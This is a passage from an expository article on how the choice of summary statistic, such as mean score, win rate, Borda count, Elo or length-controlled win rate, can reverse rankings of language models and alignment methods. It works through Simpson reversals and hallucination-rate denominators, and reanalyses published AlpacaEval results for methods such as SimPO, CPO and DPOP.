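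The theorem doesn't apply to mean scores, which use the size of each difference as well as its direction. How two methods rank by mean score depends only on their own scores, and the ranking can't contain a cycle. But a researcher who uses mean scores has to trust the judge's scale.

The theorem also doesn't show that a particular test will have this problem, since the voters' rankings may follow a pattern that prevents it. Suppose the methods can be ordered from most cautious to most permissive, and each prompt has an ideal level of caution, with answers getting steadily worse on either side of it. The rankings are then single-peaked, and majority comparisons between the methods don't form cycles.

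Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. Each combination had only three to six measures as voters, whereas an alignment test has hundreds of prompts, and one ranking that doesn't fit is enough to stop the set from being single-peaked. Majorities can still be consistent when the rankings aren't single-peaked, as they were for the 20 AlpacaEval models.

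### Rating rules that resist copies

Any rule that turns inconsistent results into a ranking has to override some of them, and rules differ in which ones they override. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) applied four rules to about 245,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of 57 models. They looked at trios in which model A won most of its comparisons with model B, and B won most of its comparisons with model C. Bradley–Terry ranked 77% of these trios in the order A, B, C, Elo ranked 68% that way, and the other two rules 57% and 51%.

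Elo nevertheless predicted held-out comparisons best, with an accuracy score of 0.90 against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry (1 is perfect). So which rating rule is best also depends on the statistic. On a smaller dataset where all models had about the same number of comparisons, the four rules predicted almost equally well, and their rankings were very close to the ranking by win rate.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo can be sensitive to copies of an agent, while a voting rule called Ranked Pairs keeps the same top choice when copies are added. Ranked Pairs goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle.

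*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a three-player game. One player chooses prompts, and the other two choose models and try to win the comparison. The prompt player earns more when the two answers differ clearly in quality. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A model's rating is how much the main model player would gain or lose by switching to it from that equilibrium. Adding copies of a model does not change the ratings, because the copies share the weight the original would have had.

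The same method protects against redundant prompts. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who kept adding models designed to get the highest rating. Under Elo, the new models specialised in whichever skills the prompts over-represented, but under the equilibrium ratings they stayed more varied. In *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Marris, Liu and colleagues extend copy-resistant ratings to games with any number of players, including games where the players' interests are not directly opposed.

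These ratings are hard to manipulate, but they don't measure typical performance. The prompt player favours prompts that separate the models, even if users rarely ask them. That conflicts with Zhang and Ranganath's condition that each prompt count in proportion to how often users ask it. A developer who wants to know which method will serve most users better still needs an average over realistic prompts.

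### Publishing more than one ranking

Researchers can also choose not to publish a single ranking. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on 52 models in 116 languages. About 72% of the votes were each offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. A single Bradley–Terry ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes.

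Neither figure shows that a single ranking is wrong. If the better model in a pair wins 64% of the votes, the other 36% cancel an equal number, so 72% of the votes cancel. Closely matched models would produce this result even if all voters had the same tastes and found the choice hard. Arena also makes close pairings more common by favoring matches between models of similar rank.

Moondra and colleagues have better evidence from votes grouped by language. Scores were much further apart in these groups' rankings than in rankings fitted to random groups of votes. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages. They also fitted 388 rankings to groups defined by language, task or both. They count a vote as covered if a ranking gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the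 same threshold.

The 96% overstates the case for five rankings. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it, and the researchers chose the five using the same votes. By this measure, two rankings would cover every vote, even if people voted at random, as long as one placed the models far apart in any order and the other was its exact reverse. Some of the groups also had as few as 50 votes, or fewer than two appearances per model on average, which tends to produce extreme scores.

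A fairer test would assign each user a ranking in advance and then use it to predict new votes. The practical proposal may still be sound, because users know which language they write in and can consult that language's ranking.

A partial order is more cautious than a single ranking because it leaves two methods unranked unless their order is secure. For example, a researcher could rank method A above method B only if A's win rate is at least as high as B's against every method in the test and higher against at least one, counting each method's win rate against itself as 50%. Choosing a different baseline from the test or adding copies of the tested methods could not then reverse their order.

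In the original ten-prompt example, this rule ranks A above both B and C. It leaves B and C unranked because C does better when the baseline is A, while B does better when the baseline is B or C. In the cyclic version, it ranks no pair. Applying the rule requires the win rate for every pair of methods, which Xu and colleagues publish for their 20 models.

A partial order can eliminate some models but may still leave several candidates for a developer who has to release one. The developer then has to choose among them for a stated reason, such as which failures matter most.

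### When the statistics must agree

Sometimes the choice of statistic can't reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A scores at least as high as method B on every prompt and higher on some. Then A's mean is higher, none of its quantiles is lower, and its failure rate is no higher at any threshold. If pairwise verdicts follow the scores, A never loses to B and does at least as well as B against any third method on every prompt, so its win rate against any baseline is at least as high. Length-controlled win rates are an exception because they also depend on answer length.

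Real methods seldom meet this condition on hundreds of prompts. One method may still have the better distribution of scores, meaning that its worst score beats the other's worst, its second-worst beats the other's second-worst, and so on. That method comes out ahead on every statistic computed from each method's scores separately, but it may not have the higher win rate.

Suppose A and B each answer ten prompts, and B scores i + 0.5 on prompt i, so its scores run from 1.5 to 10.5. A scores i + 1 on the first nine prompts, from 2 to 10, and 1 on the last. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's scores are 1 through 10, and each of B's is half a point higher than A's score at the same rank. B therefore has the higher mean (6.0 against 5.5) and the higher score at every quantile, including the minimum. Yet when the two are compared prompt by prompt, A wins the first nine by half a point each and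 loses the last by 9.5 points.

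## Pooling prompts, people and answer lengths

Suppose researchers test methods A and B on easy and hard cases, with these results:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Hard cases | 24 of 80 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| All cases | 42 of 100 (42%) | 73 of 100 (73%) |

A does better on the easy cases and on the hard ones, yet trails by 31 points overall. Statisticians call this a Simpson reversal. It happens here because A faced mostly hard cases and B mostly easy ones. Each overall rate is

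share of easy cases × rate on easy cases + share of hard cases × rate on hard cases,

and the share of easy cases is 20% for A but 80% for B. If both methods had faced the same mix, A would have led by five points, whatever the mix was.

A plain success rate can't reverse in this way when every method answers the same prompts. Each group of prompts then makes up the same share of every method's total, so the overall lead is a weighted average of the leads in each group, and a method that leads in every group also leads overall. The same is true of mean scores, and of win rates against a fixed baseline if ties count as half a win.

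A method can have the higher median in every group of prompts but the lower median when the groups are pooled. Suppose method A scores 1, 3, 3 on one group and 1, 9, 9 on another, while method B scores 2, 2, 8 and 8, 8, 8. A has the higher median in both groups (3 to 2, and 9 to 8), but over all six prompts A's median is 3 and B's is 8.

Live arenas have no shared test set. In Chatbot Arena, the two models in a comparison answer the same prompt, but different users vote on other models and may ask about different things. Suppose the table shows votes against a common opponent, with casual questions as the easy cases and programming questions as the hard ones. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes would rank B well above A, because it adjusts for the strength of each opponent but not for the type of prompt. Fitting each type separately would rank A above B on both.

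### Rates that leave out some of the questions

A shared test set also doesn't protect a comparison when each method's own answers determine which prompts count toward its rate. Suppose two models answer the same 100 factual questions. M gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. N gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45.

| Share of wrong answers among | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12% | 15% |
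| Questions the model attempted | 13% | 27% |
| Questions the model didn't answer correctly | 60% | 25% |

M gives fewer wrong answers than N but scores more than twice as badly on the last measure, which divides M's wrong answers by 20 and N's by 60. This measure is a useful estimate of how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, but it compares the two models on different questions.

The comparison can even be a full Simpson reversal. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are misleading and tempt both models to guess:

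| | M: right / wrong / declined | N: right / wrong / declined | M's rate | N's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary questions | 73 / 0 / 7 | 34 / 2 / 44 | 0% | 4% |
| 20 misleading questions | 7 / 12 / 1 | 6 / 13 / 1 | 92% | 93% |
| All questions | 80 / 12 / 8 | 40 / 15 / 45 | 60% | 25% |

In both groups, M gets more answers right and fewer wrong, and guesses slightly less often when it doesn't have the answer. Its pooled guessing rate is still higher than N's because it gets most of the ordinary questions right, so 13 of the 20 questions it misses are misleading ones, compared with 14 of 60 for N.

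*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a general condition for avoiding this problem. Many measures divide one sum over the test items by another. The condition is that every item adds the same amount to the denominator, which makes the measure an ordinary average, like accuracy. Precision, the share of a system's positive calls that are correct, fails the condition because the number of positive calls depends on the system. Win rates that exclude ties also fail it, because the number of decisive comparisons depends on the method.

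A different model leads on each of three statistics in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from autumn 2026 by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This is the firm's name for the last measure in the comparison of M and N, and partly correct answers count in its denominator but not its numerator. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 54.

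Some of the wrong-answer rates can be calculated from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Carbon therefore gives fewer wrong answers whichever denominator is used. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

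A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported both in September for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. Since Astra got more questions right and guessed less often on the rest, it must have given fewer wrong answers in total.

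OpenAI's launch post also reported a hallucination rate for the two models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the post first gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4%. Astra does better in both versions, but the figures are so far apart that they can hardly measure the same thing, even though both are called hallucination rates.

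### Gains and losses that cancel

Pooling can hide harm even when the mix of prompts is fixed. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three language models, then used BBQ to test whether bias on other attributes had changed. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In half of the questions, the text contains the answer. In the other half it doesn't, so the correct choice is "unknown" or similar.

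With the halves pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. Split by context, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell in all three when the text didn't contain the answer:

| Model | Answer not in the text | Answer in the text | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
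| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

Llama also got worse on sexual orientation and disability when the answer wasn't in the text. Paraschou and colleagues compare the pattern to Simpson's paradox, but it isn't strictly a reversal, because one half improved and the other got worse. The pooled figure correctly averages a large gain and a smaller loss, but it is a good summary only if the two kinds of error are equally bad. An error means singling out a person without evidence when the text doesn't contain the answer, but it can simply be too much caution when the text does. Someone worried about prejudice would give the first kind more weight.

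The size of the harm also depends on whether invalid answers are counted. Before training, Mistral often failed to answer in the required format, and the published percentages leave those failures out. On the 788 appearance questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, it gave 757 valid answers before training and 787 after. If invalid answers count as wrong, its accuracy on these questions fell from 85.3% to 77.7%, a loss of 7.6 points instead of 11. Counting them this way also raises the pooled gain from 6.5 points to 11.

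One way to avoid this problem is to fix the denominator before the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does this for a test of reasoning over long documents. Each model has 500 attempts, and errors and missing attempts score zero.

### Adjusting for answer length

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and developers can exploit this. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval prompts against the benchmark's baseline, which is the same model's ordinary answers. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

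The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal length, starts from a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

log-odds of winning = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ.

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so beyond a certain point extra length makes almost no difference. φ is how much length helps this model. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty, γ, which may matter more for some models than for others.

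After fitting the regression, the researchers set d to zero on every prompt, compute the predicted chance of winning, and average it over the 805 prompts. Suppose a method wins 60% of comparisons, its answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5. If we ignore prompt difficulty, the log-odds of winning are 0.41, and length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38 of that. Removing the length contribution leaves 0.02, or a win rate of 50.6%.

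(No real fit could find φ if every length difference were the same. It needs variation in length to learn from.)

Dubois and colleagues estimate prompt difficulty once, from all the models, and fit the other parameters separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the scores of the others.

The adjustment largely works as intended. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate against itself was 51.6% with detailed answers and 41.9% with concise ones, a much narrower range than without the adjustment. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Many models changed rank. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, rose 20 places, while some open models with preference training fell eight.

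Simpler adjustments did nearly as well. One averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer than the baseline's with its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter. This average had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but it is unreliable when a model rarely writes the shorter answer.

The regression has a similar weakness. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a method's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, its result at equal length is an extrapolation. The paper suggests asking such models for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths.

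### Is length a nuisance or an improvement?

AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first, because the people in its data also favoured longer answers. That changed after the benchmark became a leaderboard, where developers could gain more from the judge's preference for length than they probably could have from human readers. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat length as an undesirable way to win and try to measure performance with its effect removed.

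The objection to adjusting for length is that some answers are better because they are longer. A medical answer may need two more sentences to warn about a dangerous drug combination. If a method's longer answers win because they contain such warnings, the regression attributes the wins to length, and the adjustment removes them. The regression can't distinguish useful warnings from padding because it uses only the number of characters and the verdict.

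Dubois and colleagues found the same confusion in reverse when they tried to game their own metric. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to short length, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, although the raw win rate was 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the inflated figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

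The better correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, overvalues length compared with human voters. If they valued length as much as the judge did, removing its effect should have made the agreement worse. But the voters may still like long answers, and the Arena ranking wasn't adjusted for that, so the better correlation doesn't settle the dispute either.

Which win rate to report depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that users will prefer the new model as it stands should report the raw win rate, ideally from judges who like long answers about as much as the users do. A researcher who claims that training improved the content, and didn't just make the answers longer, should report the length-controlled win rate along with the average answer lengths, so readers can see how large a length difference the adjustment corrects for.

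Neither number penalizes a method for padding its answers. A model that differs from the baseline only in padding every answer to three times the necessary length would ideally score 50% under length control, the same as if it didn't pad. If brevity is part of the goal, evaluators have to tell the judge to reward it or set a word limit in the test.

Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

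log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting).

Formatting covers features such as headings, lists and bold text. The fitted strengths r then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same style. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include other features, such as lists, in the same way.

The case for removing style is weaker here, because the judges are the users. A language model's preference for bulleted lists may be a quirk of that judge, but people may prefer lists because they make an answer easier to read. However, Dubois and colleagues warn that internet users may attend to surface features more than to accuracy, which is harder to check. The ranking without style control is more useful for choosing a model that customers will like, while someone who needs knowledge or reasoning has more reason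 to use the controlled one. The controlled ranking will still undervalue a model whose lists and headings make its reasoning clearer.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Votes also come from people with different needs, and most datasets don't record who cast which vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on everyone's votes learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

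They prove what the usual training does in such cases. If a researcher fits a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by

Borda count of a = average, over all alternatives b, of the share of votes in which a beats b.

The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The score is the same average win rate used to rank methods in a round-robin, except that here it ranks answers and the disagreement is among people.

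Borda count can depart from both majority opinion and average benefit. Suppose three answers are worth these amounts to two groups of people:

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average benefit | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A majority prefers option *a* to both *b* and *c*, and *a* has by far the highest average benefit. But *b* comes first by Borda count, because everyone prefers it to *c*. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore score *b* highest.

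The majority could prevent this by lying. If they claimed to prefer c to b, b's average win rate would drop to 40% and c's would rise to 50%, so a would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who label data for alignment training may have the same incentive to lie whenever their preferences differ from other people's.

Pooling is harmless when people's departures from the average benefit are random, independent and equally spread for every answer, because Borda count then puts the answers in the same order as average benefit. Those conditions may hold for careless mistakes, but they don't hold for a grant that only some students need. Average benefit also isn't always the better guide. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

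Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to voters. A widely used dataset from Anthropic combines votes on which answer is more helpful with votes on which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set of votes and one on both, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness votes and 25% for the model trained on both.

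Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Where the two kinds of vote conflict, the range should be wide. The choice of statistic then strongly affects which answer ranks higher. In one version, ranking answers in the ordinary way favoured the harmful answer in 32% of the jailbreak pairs. Ranking them by the 1% quantile of the same model's predicted scores reduced this to 13%. The model's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts stayed at 66%. In another version, the quantile reduced the share of harmful answers favoured from 31% to 20% and lowered accuracy by two points.

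### Averages per prompt and per category

When researchers know which group each prompt or person belongs to, they have to decide how much each group counts. Suppose a test has 900 everyday prompts and 100 medical ones. Method A gives good answers to 80% of the everyday prompts and 60% of the medical ones, while method B gives good answers to 78% and 75%. A leads by 78.0% to 77.7% if every prompt counts equally, but B leads by 76.5% to 70% if the two categories count equally.

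An average over prompts makes sense if the mix of prompts resembles real use. Often the mix reflects which prompts were easiest to collect, and then it is better to choose weights deliberately. Weighting every category equally is also a choice, and it gives small categories, with their noisier results, as much influence as large ones. If one method leads in every category, it wins under any set of weights, so readers can see from a table of results by category whether the choice of weights matters.

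Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for its Intelligence Index, which gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, spread across nine tests. The factual knowledge test has 3,000 of the roughly 5,200 questions and tasks, so it would have 58% of the weight in a plain average over items, but it has 15% in the index. A single task in Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 computing tasks, counts about 45 times as much as one factual question does towards accuracy.

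Changing the tests in the index can also shift a comparison. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, but led on the index as a whole. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from the index in version 5.0, a change that by itself favours Astra over Sol.

The problem with the hallucination rate also affects the index. Factual knowledge makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. The hypothetical model M, with 80 right answers, 12 wrong and 8 declined, scores 8 points for accuracy and 2 for its hallucination rate of 60%, or 10 in total. Suppose a new version of M answers the 8 declined questions correctly and the other answers stay the same. Its accuracy score rises to 8.8, but the 12 questions it doesn't get right are now all wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100% and adds no points.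 M's total falls from 10 to 8.8, although it gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. If the index used the share of wrong answers among all questions instead of the hallucination rate, M's total would rise from 12.4 to 13.2.

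## Published comparisons in which the ranking changed or held

Many alignment papers report raw and length-controlled win rates side by side, so readers can see which methods change rank when only the statistic changes. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) has one of the fullest such tables. Meng, Xia and Chen trained four starting models with each of nine methods, including their own, SimPO. They tuned each method's settings and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.

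### CPO and R-DPO change places

Two of the nine methods, CPO and R-DPO, treat answer length in opposite ways. CPO trains a model to give preferred answers a higher total log-probability than rejected ones. Each extra token lowers the total, so training has to raise the probability of long preferred answers the most, which tends to make the model wordy. R-DPO adds a term to DPO that weakens the training signal when the preferred answer is the longer one.

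With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the results were:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 |
| R-DPO | 27.3% | 24.5% | 1,784 |
| DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 |
| RRHF | 25.3% | 24.8% | 1,927 |
| KTO | 24.5% | 23.6% | 1,901 |
| ORPO | 24.5% | 24.9% | 2,022 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1% | 24.6% | 2,088 |
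| CPO | 23.8% | 28.8% | 3,245 |
| IPO | 20.3% | 20.3% | 2,024 |
| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |

CPO is eighth of ten by length-controlled win rate and second by raw win rate. R-DPO goes the other way, from second to seventh.

Most of these raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.8 points if they are independent, and probably less because the methods share the same prompts. CPO's raw lead over the six methods it overtakes is 3.9 to 5.2 points, more than two standard errors in each case. Its deficits under length control are smaller, from 0.3 to 3.5 points, and only the deficit against R-DPO comes close to two standard errors. R-DPO's fall is mostly noise, because the methods in third to seventh place by raw win rate are within 0.4 points of one another, or about three prompts.

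CPO is 4.3 points ahead of R-DPO on one statistic and 3.5 points behind on the other, a swing of 7.8 points. The effect of the statistic is more certain than either lead, because a lucky sample of prompts would probably have raised both of CPO's figures and so can't easily explain the swing.

Ten models form 45 pairs. The two statistics order 12 of these pairs differently in this setting, but only 3 with the Mistral base model, 1 with the Llama 3 base model and 4 with Llama 3 Instruct. The total is 20 of 180 pairs, or 11%. CPO is in eight of the 20 and probably in a ninth. Two tables in the paper give different method names for one model in that ninth pair, but its long answers suggest it is CPO. In the other 11 pairs, the raw gap is at most 1.1 points.

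Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama 3 Instruct comparison with preference data labelled by a stronger reward model. RRHF led CPO by 37.9% to 34.1% with length control and trailed it by 31.6% to 36.4% without length control. If the standard errors were the same as in the first run, these gaps are about 1.9 and 2.4 standard errors, making this the paper's clearest reversal between two alignment methods.

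CPO also does well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions that didn't adjust scores for length at the time. With Mistral-7B-Instruct it came first, with 22.6% against 21.0% for SimPO, though the confidence intervals overlap. R-DPO came ninth of ten with 16.1%, and its interval lies entirely below CPO's. This suggests that CPO's high raw win rate wasn't peculiar to AlpacaEval, but it can't isolate the effect of the statistic, because Arena-Hard also has different prompts and a different baseline. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers, and CPO's were about 50% longer than SimPO's there too.

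The mean scores on MT-Bench barely separate the methods. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, all ten models average between 6.2 and 6.6 when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and between 7.5 and 7.8 when GPT-4 is. With Llama 3 Instruct and GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO averages 8.0 and the model it started from averages 8.1, although SimPO has the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.5% against 25.3%). Meng and colleagues attribute the small differences on MT-Bench to its size (80 questions) and to the judge scoring answers one at a time. A difference of 0.1 on 80 questions is not evidence that SimPO made the model worse, so the mean score does not contradict the win rate here.

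### The same methods with another judge setting

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same methods again in *ConfPO*. Their own method, ConfPO, is a version of SimPO that trains only on the tokens to which the model gives a below-average probability. They retrained SimPO but used Meng and colleagues' released models for the other eight methods, so this isn't an independent replication of the training. They did generate new answers and use a different setting of the AlpacaEval judge.

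CPO's reversal is larger here. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it ranks ninth of eleven by length-controlled win rate (29.8%) and second by raw win rate (38.0%). DPO leads CPO by 6.3 points with length control and trails it by 6.1 without. The standard error of each difference is about 2.3 points, so both leads are unlikely to be due to chance. RRHF shows the same pattern, leading CPO by 6.2 points with length control and trailing it by 5.0 without.

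R-DPO lost its second place in the new table, where the same trained model ranks seventh by length-controlled win rate and ninth by raw win rate. Changing the judge's setting and generating new answers moved it as many places as changing the statistic had earlier.

Across the four settings, 27 of 220 pairs (12%) change order between the two statistics, close to the 11% in the earlier table. CPO also dropped under length control in Qu and colleagues' results, which came from a different base model. So the drop is due to the method rather than to one trained model, though CPO's exact rank is less certain.

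### Three methods in opposite orders

In 2026 a smaller table produced a complete reversal. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, proposed DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO. The penalty makes the starting model's own most likely answer less probable, but only on training examples where the model still finds the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, the results on AlpacaEval 2 were:

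| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |
| AlphaDPO | 65.3% | 74.9% | 1,682 |
| DPOP | 73.8% | 78.2% | 1,970 |

Raw and length-controlled win rates rank the three older methods in opposite orders. Sun gives no standard errors, but with 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates of this size should be about 2.3 points. By that estimate, DPO leads AlphaDPO by 2.2 standard errors on raw win rate and trails it by about 3.4 on length-controlled win rate. SimPO and AlphaDPO are too close to tell apart on either statistic.

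Average answer lengths are a poor guide to how much length control will change a comparison between two methods. DPO's answers were only 13% longer than AlphaDPO's, but length control changed the difference between their scores by 13 points. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO's answers were 82% longer than R-DPO's, and the difference changed by 7.8 points. The adjustment depends on the length differences on individual prompts and on the fitted length effect, and average lengths don't show either.

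In Sun's table for Llama 3 Instruct, only DPO and SimPO change places. SimPO leads by 2.2 points on length-controlled win rate and trails by 1.8 on raw win rate, and both gaps could be noise. Meng and colleagues had earlier trained the same starting model with both methods. They also found SimPO ahead on length-controlled win rate, by 4.4 points, but in their results it led on raw win rate too, by 2.6.

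### The proposed method usually stays first

In the papers that proposed them, SimPO, ConfPO and DPOP each lead on both win rates in every main AlpacaEval comparison, for a total of ten settings. The choice of win rate changes the order of the older methods but not which method ranks first.

A new method's win on both of the usual statistics is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because researchers are more likely to publish a method that wins on both, and they often choose its settings with the same test in mind. Sun lists the five DPOP settings with the highest length-controlled win rates on Gemma. The setting used in the main table ranks first by length-controlled win rate but fourth by raw win rate, and the setting with the highest raw win rate ranks fifth by length-controlled win rate. These gaps are all under two points, so the settings may be equally good. But picking the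 highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, and DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO may not have been tried with as many settings.

A ranking can also hold while the evidence for it becomes much weaker, a change that is missed if only ranks are compared. On the Llama 3 base model, ConfPO leads SimPO by 7.0 points on raw win rate, which is more than three standard errors. With length control it leads by 1.3 points, less than one standard error. ConfPO's answers in this setting are about 50% longer than SimPO's. In all four of Yoon and colleagues' settings, ConfPO's length-controlled lead over SimPO is smaller than the standard error of the difference. Length control similarly reduces DPOP's lead over SimPO on Llama 3 Instruct from 9.9 points to 2.3.

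SimPO lost its lead over DPO in raw win rate when Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 Instruct comparison with better preference data. The two tied at 47.5%, but SimPO still led by 5.5 points with length control because its answers were shorter. Meng and colleagues also remark that better data generally made the methods more alike. If so, the choice of statistic may matter more as training data improve, since small differences are easier to reverse.

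### Choosing and rating

Bansal and colleagues converted people's ratings into win rates too, so only the question to the judges changed in their experiment. An answer won if it was rated higher than the older OpenAI model's answer, and a tie counted as half a win for each answer.

When people chose between answers, the choice-trained method led by 5.9 points, which is only about two standard errors. That lead disappeared when people rated the answers instead. The change from one question to the other, 6.6 points, could have a standard error of about four points if all four win rates were independent. The human results alone are therefore modest evidence that which question people are asked matters.

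Bansal and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways with GPT-3.5 as the judge:

| Change to the experiment | Judged by choices: choice-trained, ratings-trained | Judged by ratings: choice-trained, ratings-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model | 47.3%, 43.9% | 42.0%, 47.7% |
| Smaller reward model, ratings converted to choices before training | 47.3%, 45% | 42.0%, 46% |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 43.3%, 42.0% | 43.0%, 44.0% |

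The ranking reverses in every row. In the middle row, both reward models learned from data in the same format, so a difference in format can't explain that reversal. But the rows aren't independent, because the first two share a choice-trained method and all three use the same 553 instructions.

GPT-3.5 also supplied the choices and ratings used to train all the reward models. If it has a tendency that appears only when it rates answers, the method trained on ratings could have picked up that tendency and then received higher ratings in the test because of it. People supplied none of the training feedback, which may be why the reversal was clear when GPT-3.5 was the judge and almost absent when people were.

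### Mean, median and Bradley–Terry in 296 evaluations

Peyrard and colleagues provide the largest count that isolates the effect of the summary statistic, because they calculated every ranking from the same set of scores. However, none of the systems they ranked was an aligned chatbot.

| Statistics compared | Pairs in a different order | Different best system | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
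| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |

According to the abstract, the choice of summary statistic changes the best system in "about 30%" of evaluations. The paper doesn't explain this figure, but it may come from averaging 18%, 40% and 41%, which gives 33%. The figure for mean scores against Bradley–Terry, the comparison that matters most in the dispute over win rates, is 40%.

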